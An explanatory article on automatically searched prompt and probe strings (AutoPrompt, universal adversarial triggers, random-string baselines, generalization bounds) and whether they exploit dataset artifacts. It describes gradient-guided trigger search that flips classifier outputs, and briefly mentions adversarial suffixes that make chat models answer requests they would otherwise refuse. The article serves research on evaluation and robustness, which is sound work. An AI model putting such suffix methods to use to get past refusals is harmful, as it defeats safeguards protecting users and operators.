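# Do automatically searched probe strings generalize, or do they exploit dataset artifacts?

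## What a searched probe string is, and what counts as generalizing

A probe string is a fixed sequence of tokens added to every input of a language model so that the model's output reveals a label, such as whether a review is favorable or whether a message is an attack. A token is a word or piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary, and the prompt is the whole text that the model receives. People can write probe strings by hand, but since the late 2010s they have also used programs that search for them by swapping tokens in and out and keeping the changes that improve a score on a set of labeled examples. The strings found this way often look like gibberish, yet they often outperform handwritten ones. It is less clear whether such a string depends on features of the task or only on features of the examples.

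*AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) tests how much a language model has learned about sentiment before anyone trains it to classify sentiment. Its search method, also called AUTOPROMPT, found the five words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The model receives a movie review, such as "a real joy.", followed by these five words and a blank to fill.

The model here is RoBERTa, a masked language model: in training it received ordinary text with some words blanked out and learned to guess them from the text on both sides. It therefore gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. Each class has a few label words. "Marvelous" and "philanthrop" count towards positive, "worse" and "incompetence" towards negative, and the probability of a class is the sum over its label words:

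$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

Here $y$ is the class, $x_{\text{prompt}}$ is the review with the string and the blank attached, $\mathcal{V}_y$ is the set of label words for $y$, and $w$ is one of those words. The model predicts the class with the larger sum. The string turns the model into a classifier of movie reviews without changing its weights, and this classifier got 91.4% of the test reviews right.

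The label words also come from the data, and include some that few people would have picked by hand, such as "philanthrop". Shin and colleagues first train a simple classifier on the model's internal vector at the blank, then use it to score the whole vocabulary and keep the top scorers. Labeled examples therefore shape the result through both the string and the label words. Going from one label word per class to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about ten points, while the length of the string made little difference, so the five strange words in the string probably contribute less to the accuracy than people assume.

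GPT-2 and today's chat models predict each token from the tokens before it. The method also works with these models if the blank comes last, because the next word they predict then fills it.

### How the search finds a string

The main technique comes from *HotFlip* (2017), which fools text classifiers by swapping single characters. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended it to find strings, called triggers, that push a model towards a chosen output on many different inputs. Shin and colleagues then used the same technique for measurement instead of attack.

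1. Choose a length and fill every position with filler. Wallace and colleagues repeat the word "the"; Shin and colleagues use the model's own symbol for a blank.
2. Attach the current string to a batch of labeled examples, run the model, and compute a gradient for one position in the string. The gradient is the direction in which a small change at that position would most raise the probability of the correct labels.
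3. Rank every token in the vocabulary by how far it lies in that direction, and shortlist the top few (10 or 100 in the sentiment runs of AutoPrompt).
4. Put each shortlisted token into the string in turn and measure the real effect on a batch of examples.
5. Keep the string with the best score and go round again.

For step 3, Shin and colleagues give this formula:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k} \left[ \mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{T}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \right]$$

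$\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, and $w$ is now any token in it. $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ is the input embedding of $w$, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model's input. $p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$ is the probability of the correct label, as in the sum above, and $\nabla$ is the gradient of that probability's logarithm with respect to the embedding of the token currently in the position. The superscript $T$ marks a dot product, which multiplies the embedding and the gradient entry by entry and adds up the results. "Top-$k$" selects the $k$ tokens with the highest dot products, which form the shortlist $\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}}$.

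The bracket comes from a first-order Taylor approximation. Replacing the current token, which has embedding $\mathbf{v}$, with $w$ changes the log-probability by roughly $(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} - \mathbf{v})^{T} \nabla \log p$. The part with $\mathbf{v}$ is the same for every candidate, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking. Wallace and colleagues keep that part and write the formula for a loss to minimize. They also use beam search, which carries several promising strings forward at once.

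The shortlist saves time. Building it takes about one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas testing every token exactly would take tens of thousands of forward passes. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of such methods, describes the combination as a way to get the speed of the approximation and the accuracy of direct checking. The direct check matters because the gradient gives the slope at the current token, while a swap jumps to a different one. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses the same kind of search to find text that activates a chosen feature inside a model, found that among the sampled candidates, the tokens that improved the score were spread almost evenly across the gradient ranks, although the top ranks occasionally held an exceptionally good one.

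Shin and colleagues use three separate sets of labeled examples. The search runs on the training set. After each round, they score the current string on the development set, and the final output is the string that scored highest there over the whole run. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the reported accuracy.

Many searches don't use gradients, which require access to the model's weights. *RLPrompt* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to write the string, with the score as the reward. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes methods that delete, swap, add or paraphrase parts of an existing prompt and keep the edits that help. Later methods have a language model criticize and rewrite the prompt, or generate prompts with an evolutionary algorithm; *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm*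 (2025) covers both. The simplest method, from *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is to draw random strings and keep the best. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and how readable their output is. But every method that selects strings using labeled examples raises the same doubt about what the winning string's success depends on.

### Four questions in one

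Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers that test generalization in language processing and found no real agreement on what generalization should mean. They note that for decades researchers mostly split one body of data at random and tested on the part they had set aside. Whether a searched string generalizes is at least four questions, each of which needs its own answer.

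- Does the string work on new examples from the same source? For the five words above, that means more reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the collection that the search used. An ordinary test set answers this.
- Does it work on a new dataset for the same task? Reviews of kitchen appliances also express delight and disappointment, but "atmosphere" and "dialogue" are film critics' words. Researchers call any difference between the data behind a string and the data it meets in use a distribution shift.
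- Does it work on a new model? This is transfer. A universal string works on many inputs to the same model, and it can be universal without transferring at all.
- Does it work against an opponent who responds? Movie reviewers have no reason to mislead a sentiment classifier. Someone who writes malicious prompts has every reason to get past a detector, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector or can query it, will change the prompts until they pass.

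Which kind of generalization matters depends on the task. A company that runs one model on one steady stream of reviews can use a string that fails everywhere else. A researcher who wants to know what a particular model has learned about sentiment needs the string to work on other kinds of review, but may not need it to work on a different model. Shin and colleagues build their strings for one model at a time and present this as an advantage. A detector of malicious prompts has to work on new sources and against hostile users, and success on held-out examples from the training source is a poor guide to either.

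### Artifact, task feature or model quirk

A dataset artifact is a regularity that predicts the label in one dataset because of how people collected the data, not because of the task. The standard example comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which examined the SNLI dataset. Each SNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Paid workers read the first sentence and wrote the second to fit a requested label. Many wrote contradictions quickly by adding a word like "nobody" or "no". A simple classifier that received only the second sentence, and so could not do the task, still got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common class. Full models relied on the same cues. The best of the three tested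 scored 86.5% on the whole test set but 72.7% on the examples that the simple classifier got wrong.

Artifacts can enter a searched string in two ways. If the model has been trained on the dataset, it may have learned the artifact, and the search only has to find a word that triggers it. If the model hasn't been trained on the dataset, as with AutoPrompt, the search can still favor strings that shift the model's output to fit that dataset's labels. Shin and colleagues observed a crude form of this when one class dominated the training data. The search often produced strings that only made the most common label more likely.

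Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a simple model of biased collection. Suppose that "amazing" occurs equally often in positive and negative passages in the language at large, and that the people who compile a dataset discard each negative passage containing it with probability $r$. They keep all the positive passages and a share $1 - r$ of the negative ones, so the proportion of positives among passages with "amazing" is $1/(2 - r)$, or two thirds when $r = 0.5$. This proportion does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting ten times as many passages would only reduce the noise.

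Whether a string relies on an artifact depends on how and where the string will be used. The link between "amazing" and praise is useful for sorting movie reviews. But for testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, Gardner and colleagues treat that link as a distraction that the test must remove. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if, once the core feature is known, it still carries information about the label during training but carries none in deployment.

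A string can also succeed because of quirks in the model it was searched on. Neural networks respond to some inputs in ways that depend on chance details of one training run, and a search that tries thousands of tokens on one set of weights is well suited to finding such inputs. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the tiny changes that fool these classifiers exploit real patterns in the data, which are predictive but which people can't recognize. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that only some do, and built both kinds. Changes found by a standard method fooled the target network 99.6% of the time and a freshly trained copy 52.1% of the time. Changes he designed to avoid the shared patterns fooled the target 98.6% of the time but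 the fresh copy only 0.8% of the time. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned the comparison with retrained copies into a measure and concluded that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

For probe strings the retraining test is rarely affordable, since few people can train a large language model twice. Researchers try the string on some other model instead, which differs in its training data and often in its vocabulary. Failure there is weak evidence of a quirk. There is a further complication that images do not have: the tokens of a probe string may work on one model only, and what they bring out of that model may still be a sound judgment of the review. A string like that relies on a quirk and on a real feature of the task at once. Setting such mixtures aside, one would expect roughly this:

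| What the string relies on | New examples, same source | New dataset, same task | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance fit to the training examples | fails | fails | fails |
| Dataset artifact | works | fails, unless the new data share the artifact | may work |
| Quirk of the model | works | may work | fails |
| Feature of the task | works | works | usually works |

An ordinary held-out test set corresponds to the column for new examples, where everything except chance fit gives the same result. The test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they contain the same artifacts, and they go through the same model, which has the same quirks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a shared artifact, in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were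 always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. It had learned location instead of shape, and the original test could not have revealed this because its pictures had the same layout as the training pictures.

A string's appearance also doesn't show whether it exploits an artifact, since gibberish may use a real feature of the task and a readable word like "nobody" may work only as an artifact. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for garbled strings that reproduce the effect of ordinary sentences on a range of models. The strings relied on rare tokens and produced distinctive internal activations, yet led to similar output. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not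 So Weird* (2021) makes a related distinction for image features, between patterns that look meaningless but go together with meaningful ones and patterns that are only artifacts.

### Controls

A control is a comparison that removes the supposed cause and checks whether the effect goes away. Later work based its controls on research on probing classifiers, small classifiers that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors to find out whether those vectors encode a property such as part of speech. High accuracy may mean that the vectors encode parts of speech, or that the classifier learned the task from its training examples.

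In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and made that tag the correct answer wherever the word occurred. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these tags, so a classifier has to memorize them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear classifier scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A classifier with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have reached its score largely by memorizing words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of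 interpretability research, still presents this check as the baseline for probes.

Shin and colleagues offered AutoPrompt partly as a way around this problem, since a string adds no trainable parameters to the model. But the search still uses labeled data to choose the string, which is a form of learning. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested a similar method on GPT-2, using a prefix of freely adjustable vectors instead of real tokens, and two controls gave conflicting results. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the prefix reached 13.14% on parts of speech, barely above the 12.58% for always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. On Hewitt and Liang's random tags, with the trained model, it reached 74.48%, and its selectivity was the lowest of the three methods compared. Li and colleagues traced the conflict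 to the assumption, behind control tasks, that the probe alone memorizes the random tags. Accuracy on those tags fell to 7.66% on the random-weight model, which shows that a prompt can draw on the trained model's abilities even to memorize random tags.

Control tasks also suit sentences less well than words, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. A word keeps its random tag when it recurs in new sentences, but whole movie reviews don't recur. Random labels on reviews therefore give a string nothing to carry over to the test set, so the control can only show how well the string fits the examples used in the search. The control also cannot detect artifacts, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between artifact and label along with the task. Detecting an artifact requires something like Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which had access to the cue but not to the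 task. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has trained on benchmark questions, requires both a run with random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of items.

Another control is to choose from random strings instead of running a guided search. Lu and colleagues drew 160 random strings, chose the best on 64 labeled examples, and came within 1% of methods in which a language model proposes and refines the candidates. Because random strings can perform this well, a searched string that beats a handwritten prompt is little evidence that the search found anything specific to the task.

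## How well a string can fit a labeled set by chance

Suppose a search tries 10,000 strings, and with every one of them the model guesses at random between two classes. The search scores each string on 100 examples, 50 from each class. The model gets about 50 right with a typical string, give or take 5, but about 69 right with the best of the 10,000, which the search returns. With that string, the model will be right half the time on new examples.

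The figure of 69 follows from a formula that Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, worked out for prompt selection. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of $n$ examples right. The best of $t$ independent guessers gets at most $k$ right with probability $F(k)^t$, so its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

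The best of ten random guessers reaches 57.5% on 100 examples. The effect shrinks on larger sets, where the best of 10,000 guessers gets about 56% on 1,000 examples and 52% on 10,000. Yauney and Mimno recommend comparing a selected prompt with the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts, instead of with 50%. They tested six language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts each time. Of the 255 selected prompts that beat ordinary guessing, 56 (22%) did not beat the best of equally many guessers.

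Real searches depart from this example in several ways. Strings that share most of their tokens tend to produce similar outputs, so 10,000 of them give luck fewer chances than 10,000 independent guessers do. On the other hand, a guided search keeps each lucky gain and builds on it. Strings also differ in real quality, in which case only part of the winner's lead is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement, when the candidates are scored on a fresh set of examples, as

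$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $\kappa_K$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of $K$ draws exceeds the average, and $h^2$ is the share of the variation that reflects real differences. For the guessers, $h^2$ is zero, $\sigma$ is 5 points and $\kappa_K$ is about 3.85, so the overstatement is again about 19 points. If half the variation reflected real differences, the overstatement would be half as large.

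### A limit on the gap

A guided search uses the labels to choose which strings to try, so counting only the strings it tried is not enough. The safe approach is to count every string the search could have returned. With $k$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, there are $V^k$ such strings, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ for five tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

Start with one string, chosen before anyone looks at the examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, says that its accuracy on $n$ examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than $g$ with probability at most $e^{-2ng^2}$. The probability that at least one of the $V^k$ strings does so is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, $V^k e^{-2ng^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small failure probability $d$ and solving for $g$ gives

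$$g = \sqrt{\frac{k \ln V + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1 - d$, no string of $k$ tokens has a training accuracy more than $g$ above its true accuracy. That covers the winner, however the search found it. For $d = 0.05$:

| Tokens $k$ | Vocabulary $V$ | Examples $n$ | Largest gap $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 | 100 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
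| 20 | 32,000 | 25 | 2.05 |

Two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so the last row is uninformative. Its string length and number of examples are still realistic, because researchers have searched for adversarial suffixes of about this length using 25 requests. These suffixes are strings that get a chat model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

The number of examples has to grow in proportion to the length of the string, but vocabulary size matters much less because only its logarithm affects the number needed. Anything else chosen using the labels, such as AutoPrompt's label words, also counts toward the length. Three words for each of two classes add six tokens, which raises the limit for 1,000 examples from 0.17 to 0.25.

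For the 10,000 guessers, replacing $V^k$ with 10,000 in the bound gives a limit of 0.25, while the expected gap is 0.19. Hoeffding's inequality and the union step therefore loosen the bound only a little here. Most of the 0.53 in the table comes from allowing for $10^{23}$ strings as if each had a separate chance of fitting the labels by luck.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some models, a long enough string can fit a sample and fail almost everywhere else. They construct a model in which every possible sample has its own string. With that string attached, the model answers the examples in the sample correctly and all others wrongly. By their formula, 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 are enough to produce, with probability 0.9, a gap of at least 0.9 between performance on a sample of 100 and performance overall. Any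 guarantee that holds for every model must therefore require a larger sample for a longer string. But nobody trains language models to behave this way, and the theorem does not establish how closely real models resemble the constructed one.

### Why natural text gets a tighter limit

The union bound divides the failure probability $d$ equally among all the strings, but the shares don't have to be equal. Fix a probability distribution $P$ over strings before looking at the labels, and give each string $s$ the share $d \cdot P(s)$. The same derivation now yields a separate limit for each string:

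$$g(s) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(s)) + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}$$

If $P$ is uniform, $\ln(1/P(s))$ equals $k \ln V$ and the bound is the same as before. If $P$ comes from a language model, ordinary phrases get much higher probability. For example, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, found the prompt "Is this hate speech?" by automatic search. Given a sentence describing the task, a language model assigns this prompt a log-probability of about −17.4, so $\ln(1/P(s))$ is about 17.4, compared with 54.1 for five tokens under a uniform $P$. On 100 examples, this lowers the bound from 0.53 to 0.32.

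The shares have to add up to 1, so giving some strings a larger share leaves less for the others. Averaged over all strings of $k$ tokens, $\ln(1/P(s))$ can't be smaller than $k \ln V$, its value when all strings have equal shares. A typical random string therefore gets no tighter a bound than it would with equal shares, and usually a looser one. Readable prompts get tighter bounds, but the gibberish that token-swapping searches often return benefits little or not at all. A string with a loose bound may still work well on new data.

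Statisticians call $P$ a prior and call results like this PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues applied these bounds to CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable vectors, in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023). To classify an image, CLIP compares it with one text prompt per class and picks the closest. Their search builds each class prompt token by token, always adding the token that most improves training accuracy. They used the language model LLaMA-7B as the prior. The two bounds below are upper limits on the test error itself, so they already include the training error.

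| Dataset and prompts | Training error | Test error | Union bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-100, searched | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.471 | 0.266 |
| ImageNet, handwritten | 0.243 | 0.256 | 0.448 | 0.319 |
| CIFAR-10, searched on 20 images per class | 0.020 | 0.138 | 1.675 | 0.634 |

These bounds are very tight for neural networks. The best earlier ImageNet bound that did not use part of the data to set the prior was 0.930. The ImageNet prompts are handwritten, but people had also searched for them. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) noticed from CLIP's published code that its developers had tuned the prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

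With 20 images per class, the error on new images was about seven times the training error. With this little data, the union bound is useless and the PAC-Bayes bound is barely informative. The same experiment shows why bounds are a poor way to compare methods. An ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors had a test error of 0.038, much lower than that of the searched prompts, but its PAC-Bayes bound was 2.591.

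Akinwande and colleagues also tested whether their search could memorize labels. They randomly relabeled a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training images and ran the search again with five tokens per class. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, whereas a search able to memorize would have kept training accuracy high. At this length, then, CLIP's prompts behave nothing like the keys in Yu and colleagues' construction, and the search has much less room to fit labels by chance than the number of possible strings suggests.

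The guarantee holds only if CLIP did not learn from the images used in the search, which is hard to check because its developers have not published its training data. Akinwande and colleagues also concede that the bounds don't explain why such good prompts for CLIP exist.

Madras and colleagues wanted bounds that work with the small datasets prompt writers usually have. They searched for prompts that make Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech, using 150 to 300 examples. A search for accuracy alone returned a long question listing race, religion, ethnicity and intent to cause harm. Its error was 8.7% in training and 14.1% on the test set, and its bound was above 1. A search that minimized the bound returned "Is this hate speech?", with an error of 13.1% in training and 11.2% on the test set, and a bound of 0.468. The bounds differ partly because the prompts were scored on different numbers of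 examples, but with equal numbers they are still 0.95 and 0.47. The confidence intervals of the test errors overlap, so these results don't prove that the shorter prompt is better. As expected, though, the prompt that fitted the training examples better was the one whose error rose on the test set.

### Random strings as a baseline

Lu and colleagues drew their 160 random strings without looking at the labels, so the union bound has to cover only those 160. With their 64 examples, it limits the gap between training accuracy and true accuracy to 0.25. For a guided search over all five-token strings, the limit would be 0.67, so random search, though cruder, gives a more trustworthy training score.

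On AGNews, a set of news items in four topics, the best random string for the model Llama 2 7B scored 92.2% on the 64 examples used to choose it. Winners chosen this way averaged 80.7% on the evaluation set. Luck can account for the whole difference, because if all 160 strings had a true accuracy of 81% and made their errors independently, the best would be expected to score about 93% on 64 examples. The plain prompt "Answer:" scored 80.2% on the same evaluation set, so selection raised accuracy by half a point here.

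Selecting among random strings helped much more on other tasks. Averaged over nine tasks, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the evaluation sets was 60.7% with an unselected random string, 68.8% with "Answer:" and 75.1% with the selected random strings. Random strings differ so much in real quality that testing them on only 64 examples can identify good ones. "Answer:" is also not a hard prompt to beat. On AGNews, the share of random strings that beat it ranged from 21% for the chat version of Llama 2 to 71% for GPT-2 XL.

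Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, extended the idea to current models. They had a language model write and mutate prompts unrelated to the task, and a filter rejected any prompt that used the task's vocabulary. In each round they scored the candidates mostly on fresh examples, which leaves less room for chance fit. With Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73.2% on the test questions of seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard, an optimizer that writes prompts about the task, and 60.1% for the best standard prompt. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts roughly tied with the best alternative. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, gibberish did about as well as readable prompts for the two larger models and slightly worse for the two smaller ones.

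These gains held on questions that the search never used, so chance fit does not explain them, and neither does task knowledge in the prompts. Batorski and colleagues suggest that the prompts trigger general ways of answering that happen to help. On Qwen3.5-27B, a single irrelevant prompt chosen on all seven benchmarks together did as well as seven prompts chosen separately. The effect can also hurt accuracy. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on a grade-school mathematics benchmark with the prompt selected for it, but 14% on the same benchmark with the prompt selected for medical exam questions.

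### Choosing with few labels

Perez and colleagues studied the opposite case, where all the candidates are sensible and there are very few labels. The task was to complete facts such as "The birthplace of Dante was". For each kind of fact, they had about 12 prompts and five labeled examples. They scored each prompt by showing the model four examples and measuring the probability it gave to the fifth example's answer, leaving out each example in turn.

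The prompts chosen this way fell 5 to 7 points short of the best one, closing only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, the chosen prompt was the best one 21% of the time, against 9% for a random choice. For most of the smaller models, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and in roughly a quarter of cases the choice lowered accuracy by about 13%. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 did not consistently improve the results.

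The union bound makes this less surprising. With 12 candidates and 40 examples, the limit on the gap is 0.26, several times the differences the selection has to detect. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,100 labels. These figures are a rough guide, because Perez and colleagues select by probability instead of accuracy. For Lu and colleagues, 64 examples were enough because their candidates ranged from useless to very good. The same problem occurs with image classifiers. In *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), picking the top scorer on 32 or fewer validation shots gave worse results than leaving CLIP untuned.

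Later prompt optimizers have the same problem. In one set of runs in *SPLICE* (2026), a search gained 5.9 points on the examples used for selection but only 0.1 on the test set. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a gain of 1.3 points, but choosing among nine candidates could produce a gain of about 3.8 by luck.

An untouched test set removes this bias if researchers use it only once. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method that makes fuller use of held-out examples. They freeze a shortlist of candidates when the search ends and take a pool of examples that the search did not use. They split the pool many times, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and average the results. This average estimates how well the shortlist and the selection rule together will do on new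 data, and it is lower than the winner's own score. In their tests on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, the correction sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

### The same-source assumption

All these bounds, and the test-set estimate too, rely on the search examples and later examples being drawn independently from one source, and on the rest of the setup staying fixed. Lu and colleagues' prompts include one worked example, and when they changed it on AGNews, one winning string for GPT-2 XL dropped from 79.7% to 53.2%. The winning strings did better on average, at 72 to 73%, but no bound computed with the original worked example covers such a change.

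A string that exploits a dataset artifact can still meet the assumption. Suppose a five-token string leads a model to answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence of an SNLI pair contains "nobody" or "no". The bound implies that the string's accuracy on 10,000 pairs would almost certainly be within 0.05 of its accuracy on further SNLI pairs. A million pairs would narrow the margin to about 0.005, but the model would still not be comparing the two sentences. A prior that favors natural text doesn't help either, because "nobody" is an ordinary English word and the prior would barely penalize a prompt that mentions it.

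## Trigger words that flip text classifiers

SNLI, the dataset in which words like "nobody" give away the label, tests natural language inference. It has 570,152 sentence pairs, far more than any earlier dataset for this task. Each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and the possible labels are entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction and neutral. The premises are photo captions. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed the captions, without the photos, to about 2,500 online workers, who wrote one hypothesis for each label. The instructions gave example hypotheses for "Two dogs are running through a field": "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

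Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this example shaped what the workers wrote. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of SNLI's entailments, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" are typical of its neutral hypotheses. For contradictions, many workers wrote that the people in the photograph were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also indicates contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Length also partly predicts the label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer.

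Other datasets have the same problem to different degrees. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets with a classifier that receives only the hypothesis. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, by the widest margin on SNLI. They counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody", all in contradictions. On MPE, where people judged ready-made pairs instead of writing sentences on request, few words were strongly associated with one label and the classifier did no better than guessing.

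A classifier can ignore the premise without using an artifact. In one of the ten datasets, it correctly accepted the claim that some experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was. This is knowledge about the world that would hold in any dataset.

### One word in front of the hypothesis

Wallace and colleagues ran their gradient search on SNLI to find a single trigger word to place before the hypothesis. They averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, which both use GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors. They did not use a third model, Decomposable Attention with ELMo vectors, in the search. They searched on the development set, and the accuracies below are percentages on the test set.

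| True label | Trigger | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Held-out ELMo model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.6 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.1 | 15.8 | 28.9 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
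| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3 | 70.9 | 60.7 |

The five best triggers for entailments lowered accuracy by an average of about 89 points on each of the two models used in the search and by 90 points on the model not used in it. The wrong labels were also the ones one would expect from the trigger words. With "nobody" in front, the Decomposable Attention model labeled 99.4% of entailments as contradictions, and with "championship" it labeled 98.4% of them as neutral.

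Adding "nobody" may change the meaning of the hypothesis, in which case "contradiction" is no longer clearly wrong. The result is ungrammatical, but a reader might take it as a garbled denial. The same doubt applies to fact-checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that 8 of the 18 best triggers for such a model were negation words such as "nothing" and "nowhere", and that the largest drop came from turning supported claims into refuted ones. When the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning, its triggers were less effective. On SNLI, the doubt applies to only some of the triggers. "Championship" was as effective as "nobody", even though it is not a negation word.

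### Finding the words by counting

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a word and a class occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability of the word, $p(c)$ the probability of the class, and $p(w, c)$ the probability of both. If the word and class are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. The ratio also equals $p(c \mid w)/p(c)$, the share of the class among examples with the word divided by its share overall. SNLI's three classes are about equally common, so a word that occurs only in contradictions scores about $\ln 3$, or 1.10, which is the maximum.

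A word that occurs twice, by chance both times in contradictions, also scores 1.10. To push such words down the ranking, Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to the count of every word with every class. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted two-word phrases in SNLI's training set, and three of them show the effect:

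| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| (any phrase seen twice) | 2 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.01 |

For "nobody is", the adjusted share is $(1784 + 100)/(1784 + 300)$, or 0.904. Dividing by one third gives 2.71, whose logarithm is 1.00.

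Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses this way and checked where their triggers fell in the ranking. "Nobody" came first for contradiction. All ten triggers that push models towards contradiction ranked in the top 3% for that class, and eight of the ten that push towards neutral ranked in the top 2% for neutral. Only half of the triggers towards entailment made the top 5% for that class, but those triggers barely work.

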